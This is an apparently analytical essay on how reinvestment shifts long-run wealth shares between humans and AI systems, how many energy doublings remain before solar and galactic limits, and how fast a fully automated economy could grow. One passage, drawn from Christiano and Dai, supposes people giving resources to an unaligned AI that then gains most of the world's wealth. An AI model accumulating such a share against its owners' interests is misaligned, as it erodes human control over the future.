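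People may also want wealth for a purpose they never tire of. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives the example of a woman who enjoys each extra unit of her own consumption less than the last. She also wants to create happy artificial minds, and she values the millionth as much as the first. She spends on herself until another unit would do more good elsewhere. If a unit spent on the artificial minds is worth half a unit of her own satisfaction, then with Trammell's figures she stops at about 3 units, whether she has 10 or 10 million. If she reinvests the rest until she needs it, her consumption reduces her share only once.

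Rivalry can have a similar effect. Trammell suggests that some rich people will compete for status by owning more rather than spending more, and that wealth will gradually concentrate among them.

### A group can be thriftier than most of its members

In an earlier post, *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued that natural selection favours patience. On this view, those who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then, and the impatient will lose ground indefinitely. The same group can also suffer a one-time loss.

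Suppose humans own 99% of everything and an AI owns 1%. A tenth of the human wealth belongs to people who, like the AI, reinvest all their capital income, and the other humans spend half of theirs. After fully reinvested wealth has doubled 44 times, the heavy spenders' wealth is about 0.00002 times the AI's, while the human savers still own 9.9 times as much as the AI. Humanity's share has fallen from 99% to 91%, as in Christiano's example, but almost all of that 91% belongs to the savers' descendants. If the savers had started with only a hundredth of human wealth, humanity would have ended with about half of everything.

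The average human's spending is therefore a poor guide to humanity's long-run share. A better guide is how much human wealth belongs to people or institutions that will reinvest nearly all of their income, and how long they will keep doing so.

In the comments on the 2019 post, Wei Dai pointed out that a one-time advantage may not stay one-time if people's values are inconsistent over time, though he hadn't yet worked out how much this mattered. If each generation again keeps only a tenth of its inheritance for the future, the ratio of human wealth to all other wealth falls from 99 to 9.9, then 0.99, then 0.099. The human share falls from 99% to 91%, 50% and 9% in three generations. A trust that stops heirs from spending what was set aside would prevent this.

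### Wages in place of capital income

All these rules assume that consumers live off their capital. Someone with a job can pay for some or all of their consumption from wages, and only spending beyond that reduces what they reinvest. If a household receives a fraction w of its income as wages and spends a fraction k of its total income, then

c = (k − w)/(1 − w)

In the United States, employee compensation is about half of gross domestic income. A household that gets half its income from wages and spends half its income can reinvest everything its capital earns. If it spends 70% of its income instead, c, the share of its capital income that it spends, is 40%. If wages then fall to 5% of its income and it still spends 70%, c rises to 68%.

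Whether a person's wages cover their spending matters more than labour's share of national income. Someone who wants a fixed standard of living and can earn it will keep pace with a full saver even if labour's share falls almost to zero. But someone whose spending rises with the economy will keep pace only if their wages rise just as fast.

Trammell examines whether labour could keep a large share after machines can do all the work. People might still prefer some things, such as concerts, because humans provide them, and machines can multiply without limit while each person remains one worker. In his example, machine-made goods can bring up to ten times as much satisfaction as human-made ones. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, each doubling of their quantity cuts the value of another unit by more than half. People then spend relatively less on them and more on human work, so labour's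 share rises towards 100%.

He nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. Natural resources will stay scarce as well, and people may keep buying more of whatever helps them win wars or lawsuits. Human services take time to enjoy, so a human concert will be less attractive if machines offer something much better that evening.

Trammell also expects people and machines to keep inventing new uses for capital. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers, but people went on to invent cars and smartphones. He sees the same pattern in soft drinks, where Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals introduced new drinks.

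Trammell calls the essay a collection of arguments of varying rigour, and the soda comparison is suggestive at best. People already pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch machines. In the interview with Patel, Imas describes an experiment in which buyers valued a unique art print much more if a person rather than an AI had made it. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print fell a lot in price, while the AI-made print was worth about the same. So the preference for human work is real, but it may not extend to things people make in bulk. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of American GDP.

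In the simplest models, wages rise after full automation even as labour's share falls, because people can still specialise in what they do relatively well and trade for the rest. Trammell thinks wages might instead fall to zero, and he doesn't predict which will happen.

For humanity as a group, it also matters who pays the wages. When one human pays another to sing, the group's total capital doesn't change. Wages add to the group's wealth only if they come from outside it, for instance from AI systems that own property and buy human services. Likewise, the group's c includes only what humans buy from outside or use up from their own capital. A society that spent most of its income on human performers could therefore appear to consume heavily but lose very little of its share of wealth.

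People who expect to lose their wages may start saving beforehand. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over all work at an uncertain date, and the income once paid as wages then goes to households in proportion to their wealth. Each household therefore tries to get richer than the others before that date. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, from about 3% without it. Because the households are identical, none gains share, and all consume less than they would have liked.

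A household that ignored the race would fall behind the others and then receive a smaller part of the income that used to be paid as wages. That loss would happen once, in addition to any later decline in its share. The model assumes that everyone shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. Maresca acknowledges that most households probably don't, so a real race would be more uneven and could change shares a good deal.

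### A single loss can still be large

Dai's objection that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the future's value depends on what people would want after more thought. They might decide they should have given the long run much more weight, in which case setting aside only a tenth of their wealth would have been a mistake. In Christiano's example, humans start with 99% of all wealth and give up 8 percentage points of the final total. If they had started with half, setting aside a tenth would have left them with 9%.

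Dai saw this as one case of a general problem. People make many mistakes in pursuing what they want, and an AI that defers to their short-term wishes will carry out those mistakes. Christiano replied that by short-term wishes he meant instructions such as making the owner money while keeping the owner in control of it. An AI with those instructions could invest as patiently as any rival. That addresses bad investment but not overspending, because the owner still decides how much to withdraw.

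Christiano shared the worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-run future, and about AI giving them new ways to damage it. He was less concerned that they would drop out of the competition than that they would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In his example, if the owners of half of humanity's resources spent them all on themselves, the AI's share would rise from 9% to 17%, but if they gave them to the AI, its share would rise to 55%.

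## How many doublings are left before physical limits?

Energy is the most useful resource to count, because every factory and computer needs it and physicists know how much the Sun supplies. If energy use grows in proportion to capital, total wealth doubles each time energy use doubles. The number of doublings left before a limit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use.

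The world used more than 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, 1.7% more than in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), rounded up to 20 in the counts below.

At the Earth's distance, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. The Earth presents a disc of about 127 trillion square metres, so it intercepts about 174,000 TW:

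log2(174,000 / 20) = log2(8,700) = 13.1

The Sun as a whole gives off 3.83 × 10^14 TW:

log2(3.83 × 10^14 / 20) = log2(1.9 × 10^13) = 44.1

The gap is 31 doublings because the Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) rounds this to a billionth and suggests that capturing the rest could raise output a billionfold, if raw materials allow.

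For the galaxy, Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* uses 100 billion stars. If they were all as bright as the Sun, they would add 36.5 doublings. But most stars are much dimmer, and the Milky Way's total light is probably equal to that of a few tens of billions of Suns. With 35 billion, the count is

log2(3.5 × 10^10) = 35.0

or about 79 doublings from today's energy use. Growth couldn't stay exponential on that scale, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

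All three figures are limits on a steady supply. An economy could exceed them by burning stored fuel, such as Jupiter's hydrogen, until the fuel ran out.

### Limits that may come sooner on Earth

Solar panels on the ground could never deliver all 174,000 TW. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder designs a thin plastic panel that delivers about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, averaged over day and night. If these panels covered all the world's land and delivered that much everywhere, they would produce about 6,000 TW, 8.2 doublings from today.

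Some materials would run short before then. Binder compares the materials needed for the panels, batteries and power lines with known reserves, the deposits worth mining today. Iodine and caesium would run short at around 100 TW, little more than two doublings away, and tin at around 1,000 TW. By the same figures, the copper needed would exceed all known resources once panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, though Binder expects copper to become a constraint only once they cover most of it.

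These shortages would probably raise costs without stopping growth. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, panels without caesium should be possible, and manufacturers can reuse the metal in old equipment.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Today's energy use of 20 TW adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the 240 watts the planet absorbs on average from the Sun. After six more doublings, it would add 2.5 watts, close to the net warming effect of human emissions so far. After ten, it would add 40 watts, enough to warm the surface by about 11 °C before feedbacks such as extra water vapour.

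Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grew exponentially at around 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, or about 14 doublings. According to the Scientific American article, growth of roughly 2% a year would make water at the Earth's surface boil in a little over 400 years, or 11 to 13 doublings.

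Solar panels add less heat than nuclear power or energy beamed down from orbit, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But dark panels absorb light that pale ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam reach the same result whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet.

If people want to keep the Earth comfortable, the economy might have only six to ten doublings left before most of its growth has to move into space. This limit is partly political, since machines can work on a planet too hot for people.

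Growth could also stop because people want no more energy. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) projects that even with significant population growth, human energy needs would stay several orders of magnitude below the sunlight reaching the planet. The paper suggests that such limited needs may explain why astronomers have found no huge alien structures. The projection is reasonable for what people need, but a party that reinvests everything keeps growing after it has met its needs.

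### Matter for collectors around the Sun

To use most of the Sun's output, an economy would need a Dyson swarm, which is a large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The swarm's mass depends greatly on its design. According to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026), a collector must weigh at least 0.8 grams per square metre, because sunlight would push anything lighter outwards more strongly than the Sun's gravity pulled it in. A complete swarm of the lightest collectors, at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would weigh about 2 × 10^20 kg, less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. If the collectors weighed as much as Binder's ground panels, about 100 grams per square metre, the swarm would take roughly a twelfth of Mercury's mass. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) estimates that a shell one centimetre thick would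 take about as much material as the whole Earth.

A swarm closer to the Sun needs less material, because it has less area to cover. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) considers metal foil half a millimetre thick, orbiting at ten times the Sun's radius. It estimates that collecting 1% of the Sun's output this way would take 0.7% of Mercury's mass. That looks cautious, because about the same mass of iron foil, at that thickness, would surround the Sun completely. But sunlight there is more than 400 times as strong as at Earth, so the collectors would have to reflect most of it or run extremely hot.

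The whole swarm also has to radiate away the energy it captures. A complete shell at the Earth's distance would have an outer surface at about 120 °C, while one at twice that distance would be at about 5 °C but have four times the area. The larger shell would suit people and most electronics better.

The solar system has enough rock for either a thick shell or thin collectors. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) calculates that dismantling the inner planets would supply 42 kg for every square metre of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun. All the rocky material in the solar system, including the cores of the giant planets, would supply 650 kg. The paper's objection is that most known planetary systems have too little rock for such structures, though astronomers have probably missed many planets. The shortage would matter for thick shells but probably not for thin collectors.

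### Dyson's 3,000 years and Karnofsky's atoms

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar calculation to show why an advanced civilisation might surround its star and give off detectable heat. In a passage that *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (2008) quotes, he notes that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand by a factor of 10^12, or 40 doublings, in about 3,000 years. At the same rate, the 44 doublings from today's energy use to the Sun's output would take about 3,070 years.

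Dyson proposed using Jupiter's mass to build a shell around the Sun. Taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. At twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the shell would be two to three metres thick, with room for comfortable living space and all the machinery needed to use the sunlight.

*Making Habitable Worlds* notes that only about 13% of Jupiter's mass is usable for construction, because the planet is mostly hydrogen and helium. An economy that built only such heavy living space, and only from Jupiter, would run out of material about three doublings before it ran out of sunlight. Dyson later explained that he had meant a swarm of separate objects, since a solid shell is mechanically impossible. A light swarm also takes far less energy. Lifting 2 × 10^20 kg out of Mercury's gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in five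 seconds, not counting manufacturing.

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases the limit on atoms instead of watts. He assumes growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. The economy would reach that size within about 250 years if it doubled every year, and within 20 if it doubled every month.

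His estimate of the number of atoms is deliberately high. He uses the highest estimate of the galaxy's mass he found and assumes every atom is hydrogen, the lightest element.

The economy would have to double about 233 times to reach one present-day world economy per atom, almost three times as many doublings as energy use would need to reach the galaxy's starlight limit. If energy use also grew at 2% a year, it would reach that limit in less than 2,800 years. For the economy to keep growing for the rest of Karnofsky's 8,200 years, the value people get from each unit of energy would have to double more than 150 times.

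### Energy, efficiency and value

An economy can grow by using more energy and matter, by producing more from each unit of energy, or by producing things that people value more. According to the Energy Institute, world energy use has grown six-fold over the past 75 years and the world economy 14-fold. That is 2.6 doublings of energy use and 3.8 of measured output. The other 1.2 doublings of output came from greater efficiency and from changes in what people make and buy.

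Growth in energy and matter can clearly shift shares, because whoever reinvests more ends up with a larger fraction of the solar farms.

Growth in efficiency may not shift shares, because knowledge spreads. Suppose the saver and the heavier consumer have equal solar farms and equal numbers of computers, and a new chip does twice as much work per joule. If both install the chip as their old ones wear out, both double their computing and each still has half of the total. But if the saver paid for the research and keeps the design to itself, its share rises from half to two thirds. So a doubling in efficiency shifts shares only if one party owns the improvement or adopts it sooner.

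Efficiency may still improve a great deal. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million, or 20 doublings, and AI software by a factor of about 10^12, or 40 doublings. It separately estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth and a further billionfold with solar power from space. Together, these increases in production amount to about 48 doublings, close to the 44 for energy use as a whole.

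Thermodynamics limits how efficient ordinary computers can become. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

*Energetics of the brain and AI* applies Landauer's limit to the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, and finds a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The calculation uses less than half the correct minimum energy per operation at body temperature, so the maximum should be about 7 × 10^21. Either figure is only a few orders of magnitude above many estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second.

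Halving a computer's temperature doubles the number of bits it can erase per joule, but it also multiplies the surface area needed to radiate each watt of heat by sixteen. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the Landauer limit. Nobody knows how far engineers could take that idea, so how much efficiency can still improve is much less certain than how much energy use can still grow.

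Growth in value, like a uniform rise in asset prices, doesn't change anyone's share of wealth unless tastes shift towards something that one party owns more of. Trammell and Patel suggest that extremely rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but wouldn't want the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

The estimated erosion of share therefore depends on whether the formula uses doublings of output or of energy. If a consumer had spent 20% of its capital income over the past 75 years while a rival reinvested everything, the consumer's share relative to the rival's would have fallen by 41% based on the 3.8 doublings of output, or by 30% based on the 2.6 doublings of energy. The right figure for that period is probably between the two, since some efficiency gains belonged to whoever invested in them.

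### Can value grow without physical growth?

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible in principle. If people discovered an experience that the market valued at 10^85 dollars, one person having it would make the economy as large as his calculation requires.

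He then argues that if the experience were that valuable, a person who cared only about the average outcome would accept almost certain death in exchange for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. Even if one person for every atom in the galaxy took that gamble, they would probably all lose.

Karnofsky also supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy each live a whole year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better.

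Karnofsky's examples make 10,000 more years of steady growth very hard to believe, though he doesn't claim to have proved that value has a limit. The examples are much weaker evidence against another 50 or 100 doublings. Measured output could well keep growing for some time after energy use levels off.

If it did, a consumer with a small share could keep getting richer, but a saver would have no more sunlight to claim. Whether shares could still shift would depend on where the new value came from. If it came from inventions or works that people can own and accumulate by investing, a saver could still gain share, and 44 doublings would be an underestimate. A saver would have no such advantage if the value came from changing tastes or freely available ideas.

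### The price of resources as a warning

One sign that an economy is approaching saturation would be a rise in the share of income going to owners of natural resources. Trammell and Patel put this share at about 5% today, much less than in the distant past. They expect it to rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

As long as good sites for solar panels are plentiful, nobody will pay much for any one site, so most of the income goes to whoever builds the panels. Once every site has an owner, a new panel is useless without an owner's permission to install it. Panel makers then compete on price, and site owners can charge for most of what the sunlight is worth. The same would be true of orbits around the Sun.

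The 5% figure comes from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). They add up income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, and find that it is less than 5% of global income. The share has shown no trend for half a century, even though the world's population doubled in that time.

Eden and Kuruc consider this strong evidence that the share won't rise much in the long run. But they assume future populations will stay close to those of the past, and their result is little evidence about an economy thousands or trillions of times larger. Judging by their figures, natural resources still seem far from being the main constraint on growth.

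The warning might not come very early. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace resources, is 0.5, then each doubling of capital with a fixed supply of resources doubles the ratio of resource income to all other income. The resource share of income would then rise from 5% to 50% in a little over four doublings, and to 95% in about four more. The rise would be slower if capital could replace resources more easily.

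A high or rising resource share could also be a false sign that limits are near. Fossil fuels cause much of the variation in Eden and Kuruc's figures, so an oil crisis could raise the share for a few years. Counting urban land would make the share much higher, as Trammell and Patel note, but people pay for urban land mainly to be near other people. The share might also rise as sites on Earth filled up, then fall when cheap spaceflight opened up the rest of the solar system.

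### Doublings to each limit

Doubling the starting point removes only one doubling from each count. The largest uncertainty is which energy to include. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* explains that the Energy Institute's total counts the energy in fuel before it enters the energy system. The think tank Ember says in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that two thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat. Starting from the remaining useful energy, about 6.7 TW, adds 1.6 doublings to each count.

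A consistent count of useful energy would also subtract the losses in converting sunlight to electricity. If panels convert a quarter of the light, there are two fewer doublings left, so the two corrections nearly cancel.

The number of doublings left is much higher for space industry alone. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* estimates that people have put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, enough to catch about 10^-19 of the Sun's light. That area would have to double about 63 times to catch all of it. But space industry wouldn't have to grow from such a small base, because most of the economy is on the ground and could build panels in space.

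For a consumer that spends 10% of its capital income, an extra 1.6 doublings of a full saver's wealth would lower the share ratio by another 10%. An extra 31 doublings, the gap between the sunlight that reaches Earth and the Sun's total output, would lower it by 88%. So whether growth continues into space matters far more than exactly where the count begins.

| Limit | Size of limit | Growth from 20 TW | Doublings from 20 TW | Doublings from 6.7 TW of useful energy |
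|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1,200 TW | 60 times | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6,000 TW | 300 times | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 8,700 times | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 1.9 × 10^13 times | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| The output of the galaxy's stars | 1.3 × 10^25 TW | 6.7 × 10^23 times | 79.2 | 80.7 |
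| One present-day world economy per atom in the galaxy | 10^70 atoms | 10^70 times today's output | 233, counting output instead of energy | Not applicable |

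## How fast could the remaining doublings happen?

At its 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, world energy use doubles about every 41 years, so 13 doublings would take more than 500 years and 44 would take about 1,800. Some researchers think an economy run entirely by machines could double every year or so, which would cut those times to roughly 13 and 44 years, though most economists don't expect anything close to that.

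So far, growth looks ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a rate that doubles it every 33 years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

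### How quickly can an economy copy its own capital?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimate of fast growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder assumes that machines can do all human work but that no other technology improves. The speed of growth then depends on how fast factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

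Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US tables for 2017 cover 398 industries. Binder combines them with data on how much capital each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. If nobody consumes anything, then for every kind of good

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital stock

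The full-reinvestment growth rate is the value of g at which every industry can meet this demand and grow in step with the others.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Steel mills need $1 of machines for every $1 of steel they make in a year. Machine factories need 25 cents of machines and use up 50 cents of steel for every $1 of machines they make in a year. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $25 of machines in the factories and $50 in the mills. A stock of $75 therefore produces $100 of new machines a year, or 133% of the stock. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, g is 1.23 and the economy doubles about every seven months. It can grow this fast only if it makes half as much steel as machines by value. Any steel beyond that goes to waste, and with less steel the machine factories run short.

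The same principle applies with 398 industries. The table gives Binder's results for what Binder calls emergency utilisation, where plants run around the clock except for maintenance and other unavoidable stops. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
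| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, using Ramsey's rule for saving | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These are continuous rates, so an economy growing at 0.59 a year is 80% larger after twelve months.

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on growth because they are cheap compared with the work they replace. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its cost in six weeks. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a rough estimate that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its building and power supply, could replace more than a hundred workers. If robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much computing, growth would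 fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. Binder doesn't consider this drop significant, but it would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

Fuel limits growth more than metals do. Poorer ores would slow growth by only about 0.02 a year, but building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Before accounting for construction delays, an economy running on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year and one running on nuclear power at 0.50, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. The figure of 0.59 therefore looks optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In the later article, Binder says such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

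Delays matter more when everything else is growing quickly, because capital tied up in an unfinished factory produces nothing. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for capital in equipment and six months for capital in structures. Since builders add materials gradually, an average wait of six months means about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average wait for structures were two years, that alone would reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.49.

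The last row depends on how people save, which is as uncertain as anything else in the calculation. Binder's figures fit an h of about 1.5 and an impatience rate of about 10% a year. That rate is high unless it includes fear of catastrophe.

### From today's factories to faster ones

No existing economy could immediately grow at these rates. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output but about 17% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates the quickest way to get from the US economy to that one without letting consumption fall below today's level. Energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, takes four to five years to double in the most plausible cases. The second doubling takes about half as long.

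If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed things up, because the industries that make machines can't expand faster. Converting old buildings and equipment doesn't help much either, because most of them are in use and houses are poorly suited to factory work. If every later doubling took 1.2 years, 13 doublings would take between 19 and 20 years instead of 15.

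Later doublings could be quicker, because today's production methods suit a world where workers are expensive. Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* that existing or older methods could raise the full-reinvestment growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. Factories without people need no offices, payroll departments or vehicle cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its life.

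When robots make labour cheap, some of the best production methods are old ones. A steel mill from 1947 needs far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. The growth rate Binder calculates from US tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947 as firms replaced workers with equipment. The estimate for removing offices and other human facilities is fairly solid, but the estimates for flimsier machines and better management are much less so.

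Delays also limit how far improved methods can raise growth. Suppose capital produces twice its own value each year, but each new unit takes six months to start working. The economy then grows at a rate of 1.13 a year instead of 2. Doubling the productivity of capital raises that rate to only 1.71.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, Binder estimates an upper limit on how fast an economy could grow with technology that doesn't exist yet. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to supply the energy for another panel. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than that allows, even if nothing else limits it. Binder's thin plastic panels, with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make the whole system. Allowing for factories and processing delays, the shortest possible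 doubling time is 16 days. Across several designs and with slower transport, it ranges from about ten days to a month.

That is a limit on one industry, so the whole economy would probably grow more slowly. In a calculation with present-day technology, making energy free raised growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then became the constraint. Binder acknowledges that robots and chips need longer supply chains than panels and could hold growth back more.

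### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar estimate similar speeds using simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They define an industrial explosion as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and they divide it into three stages.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage they call AI-directed human labour, in which machines can do office work but not yet most physical work. AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones and tell them how to do their jobs better, while former office workers take up manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become twice as productive, better organisation could triple output, and the extra workers could double it again. They round the total to a tenfold gain, a little over three doublings. This gain can happen only once, because there is a limit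 to how efficiently people can work.

Fully autonomous robot factories then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One of their estimates starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value per dollar of physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which good AI management might cut to a year or less. The other starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building factories in a hurry lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one year.

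This agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the first method.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doublings at this stage could take days or weeks at the fastest. They reason that small things reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

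They expect growth to accelerate because robots become cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the total never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are. Unlimited growth in six years is impossible, so doubling times must stop shrinking at some point. If they stop at six weeks, the doubling time of a rat population, 13 doublings take just under six years and 44 take a little over nine.

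In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) rightly call the comparison with animals weak evidence. Fruit flies and rats show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they live on food that other organisms have made and don't have to mine copper or manufacture chips.

### Why most economists expect far less

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for the US economy. The median was the same among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 leading economists and about 490 other people between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of 2026's advances in AI.

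Some people close to AI development expect economic growth of as much as 30% a year, and debate doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. After participants heard the other side's arguments, the median AI expert's estimate stayed at 25%, while the median among people with strong forecasting records fell from 5% to 2.5%. The essay attributes the continued disagreement to arguments too weak to change what people already believe.

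The strongest recent case for slower growth comes from two economists who are enthusiastic about AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, and they agree that standard growth theory allows an economy to double every year. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Explosive growth would require all of the following:

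- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- Firms invest, and someone buys the extra output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Moll and Imas also suggest asking how rich people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in that time, which sounds like a big change, and 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large. They have bet that US output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

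Moll, Imas and Binder could all be right. Moll and Imas are forecasting the next 10 to 15 years, while Binder calculates what happens after full automation, whenever that comes. They also forecast GDP, which adds up goods and services at market prices, whereas Binder tracks physical output. If machines made goods extremely cheap, people might spend most of their money on things machines couldn't provide. GDP could then grow modestly while steel and electricity production doubled every year. Physical output is therefore the better measure for counting doublings to a physical limit.

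### Can a few remaining tasks hold everything back?

The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that tasks are complements, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. A house still needs a roof, however cheap the bricks are. They calculate that most growth came from putting machines to work on new tasks. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth by 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

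Binder replies that people freed from every other task can do the ones that remain. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks. Only tasks needed for physical production count, so it doesn't matter whether machines can sing or look after children.

That works for a while, but 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings. By the same reasoning, humans could do at most about one task in 8,000 for growth to reach 13 doublings, and one in 18 trillion for it to reach 44. Almost all the doublings therefore depend on machines eventually doing everything, including repairing one another and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

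Advanced chips could be a bottleneck even if machines can do every task. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, production of the most advanced chips would not grow much faster over the next decade. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, so even expensive chips wouldn't stop growth. But industry averages may not show that every advanced chip factory needs a particular machine that takes years to build. Robots able to build such machines would help, so the objection is strongest in the first few years.

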